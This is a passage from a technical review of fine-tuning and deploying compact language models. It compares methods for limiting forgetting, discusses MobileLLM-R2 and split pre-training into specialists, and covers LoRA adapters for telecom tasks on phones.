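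These results required more than a good teacher. When Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues trained the student on answers the teacher had written in advance, it did better on tool use than with ordinary supervised fine-tuning but worse than with SDFT. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) similarly found that, in programming, supervised training on the teacher's successful answers taught the model less and made it forget more than on-policy training did.

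SDFT took about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. The student also sometimes began its answers with phrases such as "Based on the text…" when it had been given no text, because the teacher had done so. Ignoring the first few tokens during training largely fixed this.

For each method, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues reported the run that did best on the new task, regardless of how much the model forgot. Their critics object to this way of choosing runs.

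### Lower learning rates

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, showed that a smaller learning rate can preserve more general ability while giving similar results on the new task. They also proposed token-adaptive loss reweighting. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the tokens to which the model gives the lowest probability have the most effect on its parameters. The reweighting multiplies each token's loss ℓ by a weight proportional to exp(−ℓ/τ), where τ controls how strongly the weights differ. With τ = 1, a token with a probability of 0.5 gets ten times the weight of one with a probability of 0.05. The training text is still off-policy, but its least likely tokens have less influence.

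Joshi and colleagues argued against the on-policy explanation more directly by repeating its supporters' experiments with other settings. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on three new tasks: the same chemistry and tool-use data, and questions from the American bar exam. They tested nine groups of older abilities: coding, instruction following, truthfulness, general knowledge, common sense, working out what a pronoun refers to, mathematics, resistance to jailbreaks, and refusal of harmful requests.

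For supervised fine-tuning, they tried all 21 combinations of seven learning rates and three batch sizes (the number of examples behind each update). They tried twice as many for SDFT because they also varied how fast the teacher changed. They selected the run with the highest sum of the learning and retaining deltas and, separately, the run with the largest gain among those that stayed within a forgetting limit. Except for tool use, they selected runs using one set of questions and reported results on another.

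A smaller comparison on tool use shows how much the settings can matter. It used the six older tests from the SDFT paper.

| Training | Learning rate | Batch size | Tool use | Older abilities | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 41.24 | 64.97 | 73.26 |
| Supervised | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 64 | 67.35 | 54.26 | 40.05 |
| Supervised | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 | 66.32 | 63.54 | 69.86 |
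| SDFT | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 64 | 67.35 | 64.39 | 69.11 |

The gentler supervised run gained 1.03 points less on tool use, a difference of one question on the 97-question test, but kept 9.27 points more of the older abilities. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues had tried both settings, among others. A developer choosing between the two by tool-use score alone would have picked the one that lost far more of the older abilities.

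The criterion for choosing a run does not explain everything, though. Of all 21 combinations, the one with the best tool-use score used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and lost only 2.8 points across the nine groups. Someone who selected for tool use alone would therefore have avoided the severe forgetting by trying more learning rates. Joshi and colleagues also had trouble reproducing as much forgetting as the SDFT paper reports, even when they selected for gain alone, and they do not know why. On chemistry, however, selecting for gain alone added 2.2 points to the new-task score and 7.1 points to the forgetting.

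They then repeated an experiment from *Retaining by Doing* in which Llama 3.1 8B trained on MMLU. With settings based on the original training script, supervised fine-tuning gained 9.34 points on MMLU and lost 33.00 points on older abilities. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, it gained 12.13 points and lost nothing. GRPO gained 11.95 points and lost 1.22. The first supervised run learned less and forgot more than the second, so there was no trade-off between learning and retention across the two.

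### What self-distillation still offers

When Joshi and colleagues chose settings by the sum of gain and retention, supervised fine-tuning and SDFT performed similarly on two of the three tasks. They repeated the comparison on Qwen 2.5 14B and found much the same pattern.

| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: change in older abilities | SDFT: gain | SDFT: change in older abilities |
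|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, chemistry | +34.6 | −1.4 | +37.0 | −3.2 |
| 7B, tool use | +28.5 | −2.8 | +28.5 | −2.1 |
| 7B, bar exam | +23.3 | −9.9 | +26.7 | −5.4 |
| 14B, chemistry | +26.5 | −1.3 | +29.8 | −3.1 |
| 14B, tool use | +7.6 | −1.6 | +6.9 | −2.0 |
| 14B, bar exam | +19.9 | −5.3 | +24.6 | −3.0 |

On the bar exam, both models learned and retained more with SDFT than with supervised fine-tuning. Training on the exam lowered the 7B model's mathematics score by about 19 points with supervised fine-tuning and 2 with SDFT. With the average loss limited to 3 points, supervised fine-tuning raised the exam score by 7.3 points and SDFT raised it by 18.5. A lower learning rate is therefore not always a substitute for on-policy training, at least on a task where large gains require large changes.

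SDFT is also less sensitive to the learning rate. On all three tasks, the range between the learning rate at which mild forgetting began and the one at which it became catastrophic was wider for SDFT than for supervised fine-tuning. This helps developers who can do only a few training runs or have no good tests of the older abilities, but they still need to measure forgetting. On the bar exam, choosing the 7B model's SDFT run for gain alone raised the new-task score by 0.1 points but increased the loss in older abilities by 3.1 points.

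Joshi and colleagues estimate that training with SDFT takes 1.9 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning. A developer could instead use that computation to try a second learning rate. To limit the number of runs, Joshi and colleagues suggest starting with small batches and a middling learning rate. If the model's scores on older abilities fall by more than 2 points, the developer tries a lower rate, and otherwise a higher one, halving the range each time. This search took four runs per task instead of 21. It found the best setting for chemistry and tool use, but for the bar exam it chose one whose summed score was 2.72 points below the best.

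The choice of tests affects how much of the damage a developer sees. At the highest learning rate, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests that required the model to write something, such as code or an answer that followed instructions, but by 3 to 8 points on tests that only compared the probabilities of fixed options. Andreakis and colleagues used tests with fixed options for their compass models, so those models may have lost more than the scores show.

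### Do the findings hold for compact models?

Joshi and colleagues ran part of their comparison on Llama 3.2 1B, with MMLU and instruction following as the new tasks.

| New task | Training | Gain | Change in older abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Supervised, harsher settings | +4.32 | −24.00 |
| MMLU | Supervised, gentler settings | +6.23 | −2.72 |
| MMLU | GRPO | +8.65 | −0.09 |
| Instruction following | Supervised, harsher settings | +26.25 | −20.77 |
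| Instruction following | Supervised, gentler settings | +24.61 | −3.88 |
| Instruction following | GRPO | +21.60 | −0.26 |

Gentler settings prevented more than 80% of the loss on both tasks, so tuning the learning rate also helps with a model that fits easily on a phone. But the model still retained more when trained with GRPO, and on MMLU it also learned more.

Some of GRPO's advantage may have come from the KL penalty in its loss, which discouraged moving away from the base model. Both 1B experiments used this penalty for GRPO but not for supervised fine-tuning. The 8B experiment on MMLU, in which gentle supervised fine-tuning matched GRPO, omitted the penalty. These results therefore cannot show how much of the remaining difference at 1B comes from on-policy data.

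*RL's Razor* is stronger evidence that on-policy training helps a compact model. It used no KL penalty in its reinforcement learning on Qwen 2.5 3B, and it compared each method's best trade-offs instead of only the runs with the highest gain. Its supervised runs included a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 16, the settings that worked well for tool use at 7B. But that was the lowest rate the researchers tried for supervised fine-tuning, and a lower one might have reduced the difference between the methods. Joshi and colleagues did not repeat this experiment.

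SDFT is a poor choice for compact models because they make poor teachers. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues found that SDFT did worse than supervised fine-tuning on chemistry at 3 billion parameters. Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Continually Post-Training Small Models via Synthetic Self-Distillation*, tested still smaller Qwen 2.5 models and found that the disadvantage was greater in smaller models. When these models rewrote the expert's answers, their average accuracy fell as low as 60% in tool use, and 8.2% of the rewritten answers left out the reasoning.

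Koh and colleagues therefore use a somewhat larger model from the same family for the rewriting. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, receives a question and the expert's answer, and rewords the answer. A program discards any version whose final answer has changed. The small model then trains on the remaining versions with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The chemistry scores were as follows.

| Qwen 2.5 model | Supervised, original answers | SDFT | Supervised, answers rewritten by the 7B model |
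|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 56.8 | 38.5 | 63.7 |
| 1.5B | 64.9 | 53.6 | 67.1 |
| 3B | 68.8 | 65.9 | 69.6 |

Across the three model sizes and four sets of new tasks, the rewritten answers raised the average score on the new tasks from 52.2 to 56.4. On 14 tests of older abilities, the average was 42.8 for the base models, 40.5 after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, 41.3 after SDFT and 41.7 with the rewritten answers. DFT, an existing method that also gives less weight to improbable tokens, averaged only 39.8 on the new tasks and retained no more of the older abilities than ordinary fine-tuning did. Koh and colleagues did not test Lin and colleagues' version of this idea, but DFT's result is a reason to test that version carefully before using it on a compact model.

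The style of the rewritten answers mattered as well as their accuracy. On tool use, the much larger Gemma 4 31B rewrote 99.3% of the answers correctly, compared with 84.1% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Yet the small Qwen models learned about equally well from both, and best from Qwen 2.5 14B, which rewrote 81.8% correctly. The small models gave a higher probability to text from other Qwen models, so learning it required smaller changes to the models.

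These results partly reconcile the two sides. They support the idea that a model forgets less when the training answers are close to its own, but the rewriting method is off-policy, so the small model did not have to generate the answers itself. In another experiment, Koh and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on the same mathematics problems with three kinds of answers: a larger model's long reasoning, that model's short solutions, and the 3B model's own correct solutions. Training on its own solutions gave the best mathematics scores and the least forgetting. This conflicts with the severe forgetting that Chen, Razin and colleagues saw when a model trained on answers it had generated in advance. The models and settings differed, and neither experiment shows why the results conflict.

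A lower learning rate may work in the same way, by keeping the fine-tuned model's probabilities close to the base model's. Joshi and colleagues looked for warning signs during training, but neither the size of the weight changes nor the loss on the new task separated the bad runs from the good ones. They did not report the KL divergence on the new task, the measure that predicted forgetting in *RL's Razor*. Measuring it across their learning rates would directly test whether the two explanations are the same.

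In their main comparison, Koh and colleagues trained each model once and used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for every method, the same rate as the harsher supervised run in Joshi and colleagues' tool-use comparison. At a lower rate, ordinary supervised fine-tuning might have retained as much as the rewriting method, which led by only 1.2 points on older abilities. The rewriting method had a larger lead in learning, 4.2 points, and it adds nothing to the model deployed on the device.

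### Tokens missing from the new data

In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trace much of the forgetting to one part of the model when the new text uses a different vocabulary. They trained models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters on text such as Korean, without replay, and measured how much the loss rose on text similar to the pre-training data.

A language model ends with an output matrix that has one row of weights, wₜ, for each token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies each row by its internal summary of the text, h, to get the token's score, and turns the scores into probabilities p. For each row, the gradient, which tells the training program how to change the weights, is

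(pₜ − 1) · h if t is the correct next token, and pₜ · h if it is not.

A token that never occurs in the new data is never the correct one, so every training step lowers its score. The gradient is tiny because pₜ, the probability the model gives the token, is tiny. But Adam, the standard method for updating weights, divides each weight's average gradient by roughly its usual size √v plus a small constant ε. A tiny gradient that always points the same way therefore changes the weight almost as much as a large one would.

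Raising ε for the output matrix alone stops most of this drift. An output-matrix weight with √v = 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is within the typical range that Han and colleagues measured, takes 83% of a full step with the usual ε of 10⁻⁸ and 0.05% with ε = 10⁻⁴. Rows for tokens that do occur in the new data have larger gradients, so the change slows them less.

In seven of eight models trained on Korean, this removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting without a clear loss of learning. The eighth, with 160 million parameters, broke down at the learning rate that would otherwise have been chosen for it. In Qwen 2.5 0.5B, loss on old text rose by 0.20 instead of 0.63. A lower learning rate also reduced this model's forgetting, but the model learned less Korean. In Joshi and colleagues' best cases, by contrast, gentler settings reduced learning very little.

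The change to ε has to be in place during training. When Han and colleagues tried to undo the drift after training, they recovered less than 5% of the lost performance. They found that training had made other changes to the same matrix, which compensate for the drift and protect old abilities. A later edit either erases these changes or removes the drift they compensate for.

Developers can estimate the risk of forgetting before training by counting tokens. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, Han and colleagues calculated how much of the old text consisted of tokens that occurred fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. The figure was 34% for mathematics, 56% for code and 63% for Korean, and forgetting increased in the same order. Developers can use the count to rank datasets for one model, but not to predict how much different models will forget.

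The method helps much less when the new text has a familiar vocabulary. With English instructions, it removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting, compared with 30% to 43% for Korean instructions in the same format. Most of the damage from English instructions was outside the output matrix, in weights that served both old and new abilities. The output matrix is therefore unlikely to explain most of the forgetting in the chemistry and bar-exam experiments.

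The finding is a reason to leave the output matrix frozen when training adapters, as LoRA normally does. When Han and colleagues trained the output matrix along with a LoRA adapter on Qwen 2.5 0.5B, forgetting increased 23-fold. Raising ε for that matrix removed 91% of it.

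## Sharing pre-training across domains: MobileLLM-R2 and split training

A company that trains its own models can choose when to specialise them, instead of fine-tuning a finished model. It can train on all domains together and aim for one good generalist, as Zhao and colleagues did at Meta with the 2.5-billion-parameter MobileLLM-R2. Or it can stop the shared training partway and continue training a separate copy of the model for each domain. In the Apple paper *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) work out when to make the split.

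### Why domains compete inside a small model

With a fixed number of training tokens, more code means less of everything else. In a small model, the domains also compete for parameters.

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and tested how many of the facts a model could complete. A 70-million-parameter model learned almost none when biographies made up 25% of the text or less, and improved steadily only above 30%. At 20%, it could still complete almost none of the facts after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

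They compare the model to someone packing a knapsack. Training uses each bit of capacity where it lowers the average loss most. Let r be the share of biographies, g the amount by which one more bit lowers the loss on biographies, and w the amount by which it lowers the loss on web text. The model starts learning biographies only when

r · g > (1 − r) · w.

A larger model has learned most of the common patterns in web text, so its w is smaller and it needs a smaller share of biographies in its training data. A mixture that suits a large model may therefore teach a small one nothing about a rare domain.

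Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, found that increasing model size also helps some domains more than others. They trained small, medium and large models on a mixture of mathematics and general knowledge. On general knowledge, the large model improved on the small one by 4.3 times as much as the medium model did, compared with 2.4 times as much on mathematics.

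Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), a team unconnected with Meta's, measured the competition at more realistic sizes in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*. They removed standalone program code from the pre-training data and replaced it with more text from the other domains. The science column below averages the two ARC tests, and the programming column gives scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

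| Model | Science, with code | Science, without code | Programming, with code | Programming, without code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 31.3 | 41.9 | 24.4 | 2.4 |
| 5B | 66.6 | 69.9 | 48.8 | 25.0 |

Training without code raised the small model's science score by 10.6 points and the larger model's by 3.3. This fits the capacity explanation, but the 1B model trained with code scored only about 6 points above guessing, so it may have been slow to learn how to answer multiple-choice questions. The paper's results for mixtures of experts are less reliable because it reports identical averages for the models with 16 and 32 experts in four of five categories, which looks like a copying error.

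### How Meta chose the mixture

Zhao and colleagues started with more than 15 trillion tokens from 194 sources. A program sorted samples into 64 clusters and scored each candidate text by how closely its short word sequences matched those of a target cluster. It then selected texts at random, with higher-scoring texts more likely to be chosen. Each source's share of the selected texts became its weight in the mixture. One full search took about 2,000 processor-hours and involved no model training.

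The team then trained a model on 50 billion tokens of each candidate mixture and tested it on 20 benchmarks in six categories, each with equal weight. They preferred mixtures that raised the average score without reducing the "sampling lift", which is the percentage of problems a model solves at least once in 16 attempts minus the percentage it solves in a single attempt. A model that solves 55% in 16 attempts and 20% in one has a lift of 35 points, which gives later training correct answers to reinforce. The team used the scores to adjust the mixture for each new round and stopped when the scores no longer improved.

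If a skill stayed weak regardless of its weight, the team generated synthetic text for it. They kept this text only if it raised scores on that skill's tests without lowering scores on the others.

### Bridge documents

Much of the synthetic text consists of "bridge" documents, which combine the content of two competing domains. The three kinds are explanations of program code in ordinary language, reasoning about encyclopedia articles, and mathematical problems written as factual or scientific prose. A problem about two trains, for instance, might become a passage on relative speed. The idea is that a small model can learn two domains together more easily if some of its training text combines them.

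Llama 3 8B wrote 92.4 million of these documents from existing texts, using one fixed prompt for each kind of document. A program removed documents that were too short, too long or repetitive, and a model checked the rest against their originals. This left 108 billion unique tokens. Bridge documents made up 15.8% of the final mixture, or about 189 billion of the 1.2 trillion pre-training tokens, so pre-training used each unique bridge token almost twice on average. General web text made up 59.2% of the mixture.

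Zhao and colleagues tested the bridges by comparing models trained with and without them for 50,000 steps, a twelfth of the full run. The model with bridges did better on all 19 benchmarks, by 1.27 points on average (39.03 compared with 37.76). The gains ranged from 0.09 points on a hard reasoning test to 2.97 on ARC-Easy.

The consistency is less surprising than it looks, because the team used all 19 benchmarks, plus one other, to choose the mixture. They had also decided in advance to discard synthetic text that worsened results on any of the other tests. The larger problem is that they describe no comparison with ordinary synthetic text. Llama 3 8B is bigger than MobileLLM-R2 and was trained on far more data, so any text it wrote might have helped, whether or not that text connected two domains.

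Zhao, Fang and colleagues found some independent evidence that the form of the text matters. They trained a simple classifier to tell program code from prose, then used it to pick out mathematical texts laid out in clear, code-like steps. Replacing part of the mathematics data with these texts, without increasing the total, raised mathematics scores by an average of 17.6% relative to the original mixture. Programming scores fell by only about 1%, but scores on the easier GSM8K mathematics problems fell by 6.3%.

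### What MobileLLM-R2 can do

With 4-bit weights and an 8-bit KV cache, MobileLLM-R2 needs 3.0 GiB of memory for a 32,000-token context. The weights take 1.5 GiB, the cache 1.1 and working buffers 0.4. This is within the 4 GiB that the team assumes an app can use on an 8 GB iPhone, but over the 2 GB that *Mobile AI is different* considers safe. A 4,000-token context would need an eighth of the cache, reducing the total to about 2 GiB. The team took these measurements on an Apple M4 Max laptop, where the model needed 32 seconds to read a 32,000-token prompt, and did not run it on a phone.

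The team aimed to build an agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. SWE-Bench Verified tests whether the model can fix real problems in software projects, and BFCL V4 tests whether it calls the right functions. Terminal-Bench sets tasks on a command line, and Aider Polyglot tests code editing in several programming languages.

| Test | MobileLLM-R2 (2.5B) | Qwen 3.5 2B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
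|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 30.9 | 15.6 | 7.3 |
| BFCL V4 | 50.6 | 48.9 | 53.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | 5.2 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| Aider Polyglot | 6.5 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 56.5 | 65.9 | 65.8 |

MobileLLM-R2 fixes almost twice as many software problems as the next-best model tested, but it scores lower on knowledge than either of the others in the table. It leans heavily towards code and mathematics for a generalist model. The comparison omits Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-2.6B*, another agent model of about the same size, which the company says runs in under 2.5 GB.

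MobileLLM-R2's low number of pre-training tokens, a thirtieth of Qwen 3 1.7B's, is also less remarkable than it seems, because the two counts are not directly comparable. At every position in the text, MobileLLM-R2 learned to match the next-token probabilities of Muse Glimmer, a Meta model with 30 billion parameters. These probabilities carry more information than the token that actually came next.

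One experiment supports keeping different skills together. The team tried three versions of the later training, using long written reasoning, agent tasks, or both.

| Later training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 90.8 | 31.4 | 0.0 |
| Agent tasks only | 30.0 | 12.0 | 25.4 |
| Both | 91.2 | 29.3 | 27.0 |

The model trained on both nearly matched the first version on reasoning and did slightly better than the second version on software problems, so 2.5 billion parameters were enough to learn both skills.

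### Can later training make up for gaps in pre-training?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that post-training (the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant) improves what the model can already do but "does not reliably recover what it cannot". They applied the same two stages of supervised fine-tuning to copies of the model saved at different points in pre-training. A copy saved a third of the way through scored 39.7 on BFCL V4, compared with 46.8 for one saved at the end.

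However, the earlier copy was weaker in general, so this mainly shows that more pre-training helps. The team does not report a direct test, which would leave one skill out of pre-training, keep the length of pre-training the same and try to teach the skill afterwards.

Between pre-training and post-training, the model trained on another 210 billion tokens in two phases. The second phase, which was 49% mathematics and 39% code, raised the model's MATH500 score from 37.2 to 45.0 but lowered its MMLU score from 61.0 to 54.4. Post-training brought MMLU back up only to 56.5.

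Instruction following did recover after the second stage of supervised fine-tuning, on reasoning and agent tasks, cut its score from 68.6 to 52.5. On-policy distillation, in which the model generates its own answers and Muse Glimmer's probabilities guide each token, then raised the score to 67.1. It also raised the score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, from 35.7 to 45.2, although the distillation data contained only mathematics, code and agent tasks. So late training can restore some abilities, at least with a strong teacher.

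### Adding the specialist data from the beginning

A company that needs a model for one specialism can mix its specialist text into pre-training and then fine-tune on the same text. Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* with a 1-billion-parameter model, 200 billion pre-training tokens and collections of about 300 million tokens each on music, chemistry and mathematical proofs. When a collection made up 5% of the mixture, pre-training went through it about 33 times.

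After fine-tuning, these models had a loss 0.8% to 2.0% lower in their domain than models that first saw the specialist text during fine-tuning. To put these small differences in context, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model the usual way. Introducing the specialist text earlier closed 133% of the gap between the two model sizes on proofs, 81% on music and 23% on chemistry. The smaller model therefore beat the larger one on proofs, which is valuable on a phone.

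The early data also reduced forgetting. Models that had already seen the domain needed to change less during fine-tuning, and their loss on general web text rose less. Ordinary replay during fine-tuning helped with the music data, but not as much as early exposure.

The method needs a fair amount of specialist text. With only 3 million tokens of music, the repetition caused overfitting in long runs, where the model fitted its training examples ever more closely but did worse on new ones. With 30 million tokens, adding the music only in the last tenth of pre-training worked better. Most app developers cannot use the method because they start from someone else's model.

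### Splitting one model into sixteen

Seto and colleagues sort web text into 16 clusters by topic. They train one model on all the text for D tokens, then train a separate copy of it on each cluster for D′ tokens. Training uses D + 16D′ tokens in total. When a request arrives, a router compares the opening of the request with the centre of each cluster and sends the request to the specialist trained on the nearest cluster.

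In a test of split training, a small model had to memorise two invented phone books, each with 80,000 names and numbers. If the books were identical, it was always better to keep training one model on both. If they shared half their entries or none, accuracy was highest when the shared stage took 20–40% of the training budget. With much longer shared training, accuracy fell towards zero, because one model could not memorise both books accurately.

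To predict the best moment for real text, they fitted this relation for the loss on one domain, where N is the number of parameters:

L = E₀ + E_Δ + A / (D′^α₁ + c · D^α₂) + B / N^κ,

E_Δ = Eₚ / [(1 + (N/Nₛ)^γ₁) · (1 + (D′/Dₛ)^γ₂)].

E₀ is the loss that remains however large the model is and however long it trains. The last term in the first line is the loss added by having few parameters. The third term falls with both kinds of training, and c and the two exponents determine how much a shared token reduces the loss compared with a specialist one. E_Δ is the extra loss from making a small model learn everything. It shrinks as the model grows or trains longer on its own domain, but it does not contain D, so more shared training cannot reduce it. This helps explain the paper's estimate that, at large budgets, ordinary pre-training can need up to 50 times as much data to match split training.

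The relation can predict losses outside the data used to fit it, which matters because its twelve fitted constants make overfitting a risk. With constants fitted on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, it predicted 144 losses of 2.7-billion-parameter models with an average error of 0.012. It explained 93.4% of the variation in those losses, compared with 91.0% for an earlier relation from *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (Liew and Kato, 2025).

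The best split minimises the average loss over all domains for a fixed total D + 16D′. One more shared token benefits all 16 models, whereas one more token for every specialist uses 16 tokens of the budget. Splitting therefore starts to help when an extra token per specialist lowers the average loss more than 16 times as much as an extra shared token. With a larger budget, it is better to continue the shared stage beyond that point.

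Under the relation, a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a budget of 720 billion tokens should use 340 billion for shared training. The other 380 billion are divided among the specialists, at about 24 billion each. The shared stage takes less than half of the total budget, but it provides 93% of the tokens each specialist is trained on.

### Scores and storage

Seto and colleagues compared the two approaches using equal training compute on eight multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. The table gives the average scores, along with the storage and memory the weights would need at 4 bits each. The researchers did not test the models at that precision.

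| Models on the device | Average score | Flash | DRAM for the model in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1.3B model | 62.3 | 0.65 GB | 0.65 GB |
| Sixteen 1.3B specialists | 64.3 | 10.4 GB | 0.65 GB |
| One 2.7B model | 64.2 | 1.35 GB | 1.35 GB |
| Sixteen 2.7B specialists | 65.6 | 21.6 GB | 1.35 GB |
| One 6.7B model | 65.1 | 3.35 GB | 3.35 GB |

Sixteen small specialists match one model twice the size of each. On a phone, loading one specialist at a time would use 0.7 GB less DRAM than the larger model and generate text about twice as fast, but storing all sixteen would take up 9 GB more flash. Each change of specialist would mean reading 0.65 GB from flash, which takes about a third of a second at an assumed 2 GB per second. If the app keeps two specialists loaded to avoid this delay, the DRAM saving disappears.

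A device could also store fewer specialists. In a smaller experiment with 1.3-billion-parameter models, all sixteen together scored 61.5. Seven specialists chosen to suit the eight tests scored 61.0, and two chosen for MMLU alone scored 59.6. The seven would take up 4.6 GB. The two would take up 1.3 GB, about as much as a single 2.7-billion-parameter model.

Specialists had a clearer advantage on specialised text. Their perplexity was 16% lower than a single model's on legal documents, 10% lower on scientific papers and 4% lower on mathematics exercises. These domains, like the clusters, were fairly broad. Liew and Kato studied a bigger change, from web text with only about 0.3% code and mathematics to datasets of pure code or pure mathematics. The best time to split might be different in their setting.

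### Outside the trained domains

Seto and colleagues do not report how much a specialist forgets compared with the shared model it came from. Their scores also depend on the router choosing well from the start of a text, which can be misleading. In a test with 10,000 texts, the first 32 tokens were enough to retrieve the full text 88% of the time, but the first 8 tokens only 48%. The router should make fewer mistakes than these figures suggest, because picking the right one of 16 clusters is easier than finding the exact text, but a very short opening is still a weak guide. The chosen specialist handles everything that follows, and the paper does not test a conversation that moves from a contract to a recipe, or a legal question that also needs arithmetic.

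MobileLLM-R2 avoids the routing problem, but its tests have gaps. The three benchmarks that Zhao and colleagues label "out-of-distribution" all involve software or tools, which are close to what the model trained on. They filtered the training text for English and report no tests of other languages or of harmful requests. They also did not fine-tune the finished model for a new task to see which earlier abilities it would lose.

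The two papers also don't show which approach makes a better assistant. MobileLLM-R2 went through extensive post-training, while the split models are base models that have not learned to follow instructions. Turning them into assistants could mean post-training all sixteen separately. Although the specialists differ only in the last 7% of their training, the phone has to store a complete set of weights for each one.

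## One frozen model with an adapter for each task

LoRA adapters need less storage than Seto and colleagues' sixteen specialists, because the adapters all share one frozen base model. But a program or person has to decide which adapter, if any, suits each request.

### Six adapters for telecom work

*Towards Edge-deployable Telecom Intelligence with Efficient Small Language Models* (2026) applies this design to the technical work of running mobile networks. The researchers froze three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters each and trained six adapters for each model, one per task category. They argue that earlier fine-tuning overlooked how much the knowledge and reasoning differ between kinds of telecom work. In *How Small Can 6G Reason?* (2026), Ferrag and colleagues found the best balance between stable answers and compute use at about 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, which is near the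 size of these models.

The adapters were tested on a suite of benchmarks from the GSMA, the trade body for mobile operators. The GSMA lists seven tests with 16,866 questions in total, and *TelecomGPT-R1* (2026), a paper on a larger telecom model, describes what each test requires.

| Test | Questions | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| TeleQnA | 10,000 | Answer multiple-choice questions on telecom standards |
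| 3GPP-TSG | 3,780 | Match a text to one of 16 groups that write mobile standards |
| TeleMath | 1,500 | Solve numerical problems in wireless engineering |
| TeleLogs | 586 | Identify the type of fault from network logs |
| TeleTables | 500 | Look up values in tables from the standards |
| srsRANBench | 300 | Answer questions about the code of an open-source radio network |
| ORANBench | 200 | Answer questions about O-RAN, an open design for radio networks |

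With the adapters, the small models came closer to the scores of larger ones and occasionally beat them. This is useful where memory is limited, but it is weak evidence that the tasks need separate adapters, because a general model of any size may know little about telecom. An earlier paper on the larger telecom model, also called *TelecomGPT-R1* (2026), reports that this model, with 9 billion parameters and a single adapter trained on all the tasks together, averaged 82.1% across the seven tests. The best general model in the comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 75.6%.

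*Building Telecom Language Models with RSOD* (Nagesh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares separate adapters with a shared one more directly, using Llama 3.1 8B. The team, at the broadband company Calix, first trained all the model's weights on 48 million tokens of telecom text. They then froze the weights and trained six adapters, each on a different subject, such as routing or fault diagnosis. They trained a seventh adapter on all six subjects through on-policy distillation, using each subject's adapter as the teacher.

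Another language model graded the answers to 2,850 new questions. The original Llama averaged 12.87 out of 25. The six adapters averaged 21.76, with the right one switched on for each question, and the single adapter averaged 21.71. The single adapter therefore did almost as well as the six, but training it this way required the six to exist first. Some of the improvement over the original Llama may come from the extra training of the base model. The test prompts were tailored to each subject, and the single adapter's score fell to 20.00 with a neutral prompt.

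These results come from models with 8 and 9 billion parameters and may not hold for models under 2 billion, where learning one subject may interfere more with learning the others. At any model size, separate adapters also let a developer retrain the one for network logs without affecting the other five.

Each question in a benchmark comes labelled with the test it belongs to, so an experimenter can always switch on the right adapter. Some network software could do the same, since a program that analyses fault logs sends the model only that task. An engineer who types questions into a chat window doesn't label them by task.

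### The memory for ten adapters

Suppose a model with 1.5 billion parameters has a width of 2,048 and 24 layers, and each adapter covers four square matrices per layer at rank 16. By the formula r(d + k), one adapter has

24 × 4 × 16 × (2,048 + 2,048) = 6.3 million parameters,

which take 12.6 MB at 16 bits each. The base model takes 750 MB at 4 bits, so the base and ten adapters together need 0.88 GB. Ten full copies of the model would need 7.5 GB. If the device keeps idle adapters in flash, the weights in DRAM come to only 0.76 GB.

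Full fine-tuning is still common. Open Telco AI's *OTel-LLM-4B-IT*, for example, is a telecom model whose developers retrained all 4 billion parameters. Across the main models in its family, full fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers based on a supplied text by 3.7 to 10.0 percentage points. Six models of this size would need 12 GB at 4 bits per parameter.

Adapters are not always tiny, though. Nagesh and colleagues used rank 64 and also adapted the feed-forward matrices, which are larger than the attention matrices. On Llama 3.1 8B, each adapter then has 168 million parameters and takes 336 MB at 16 bits. Six would take 2 GB, half as much as the base model at 4 bits. Combining the six into one saves 1.7 GB and removes the need for a router.

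A phone's software can also make switching adapters difficult. The neural processing unit (NPU), the part of the chip that runs neural networks most efficiently, normally runs a compiled version of the model that cannot be changed during use. In *Unlocking the Edge deployment and ondevice acceleration…*, Kodavanti, Vajrala and colleagues (2026) at Samsung tested three ways around this limit, using a 1-billion-parameter model and two tasks on a Galaxy S24.

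| Method | Model size | First token | Each later token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adapters | 718 MB | 45 ms | 22 ms |
| A compiled version for each task, sharing most weights | 1.1 GB | 45 ms | 22 ms |
| All adapters built in, with the unused ones masked | 894 MB | 75 ms | 30 ms |
| Adapter supplied as an input, like the prompt | 686 MB | 52 ms | 25 ms |

The last method suits a phone with many tasks because new adapters don't enlarge the compiled model. However, all the adapters must have the same dimensions, so a simple task takes as much adapter memory as the hardest one. The method also slows the model from about 45 to 40 tokens a second. The slowdown can be more serious, and *zFLoRA* (2025) reports significant delays from the same method on a Galaxy S25+ with adapters of rank 32 to 128.

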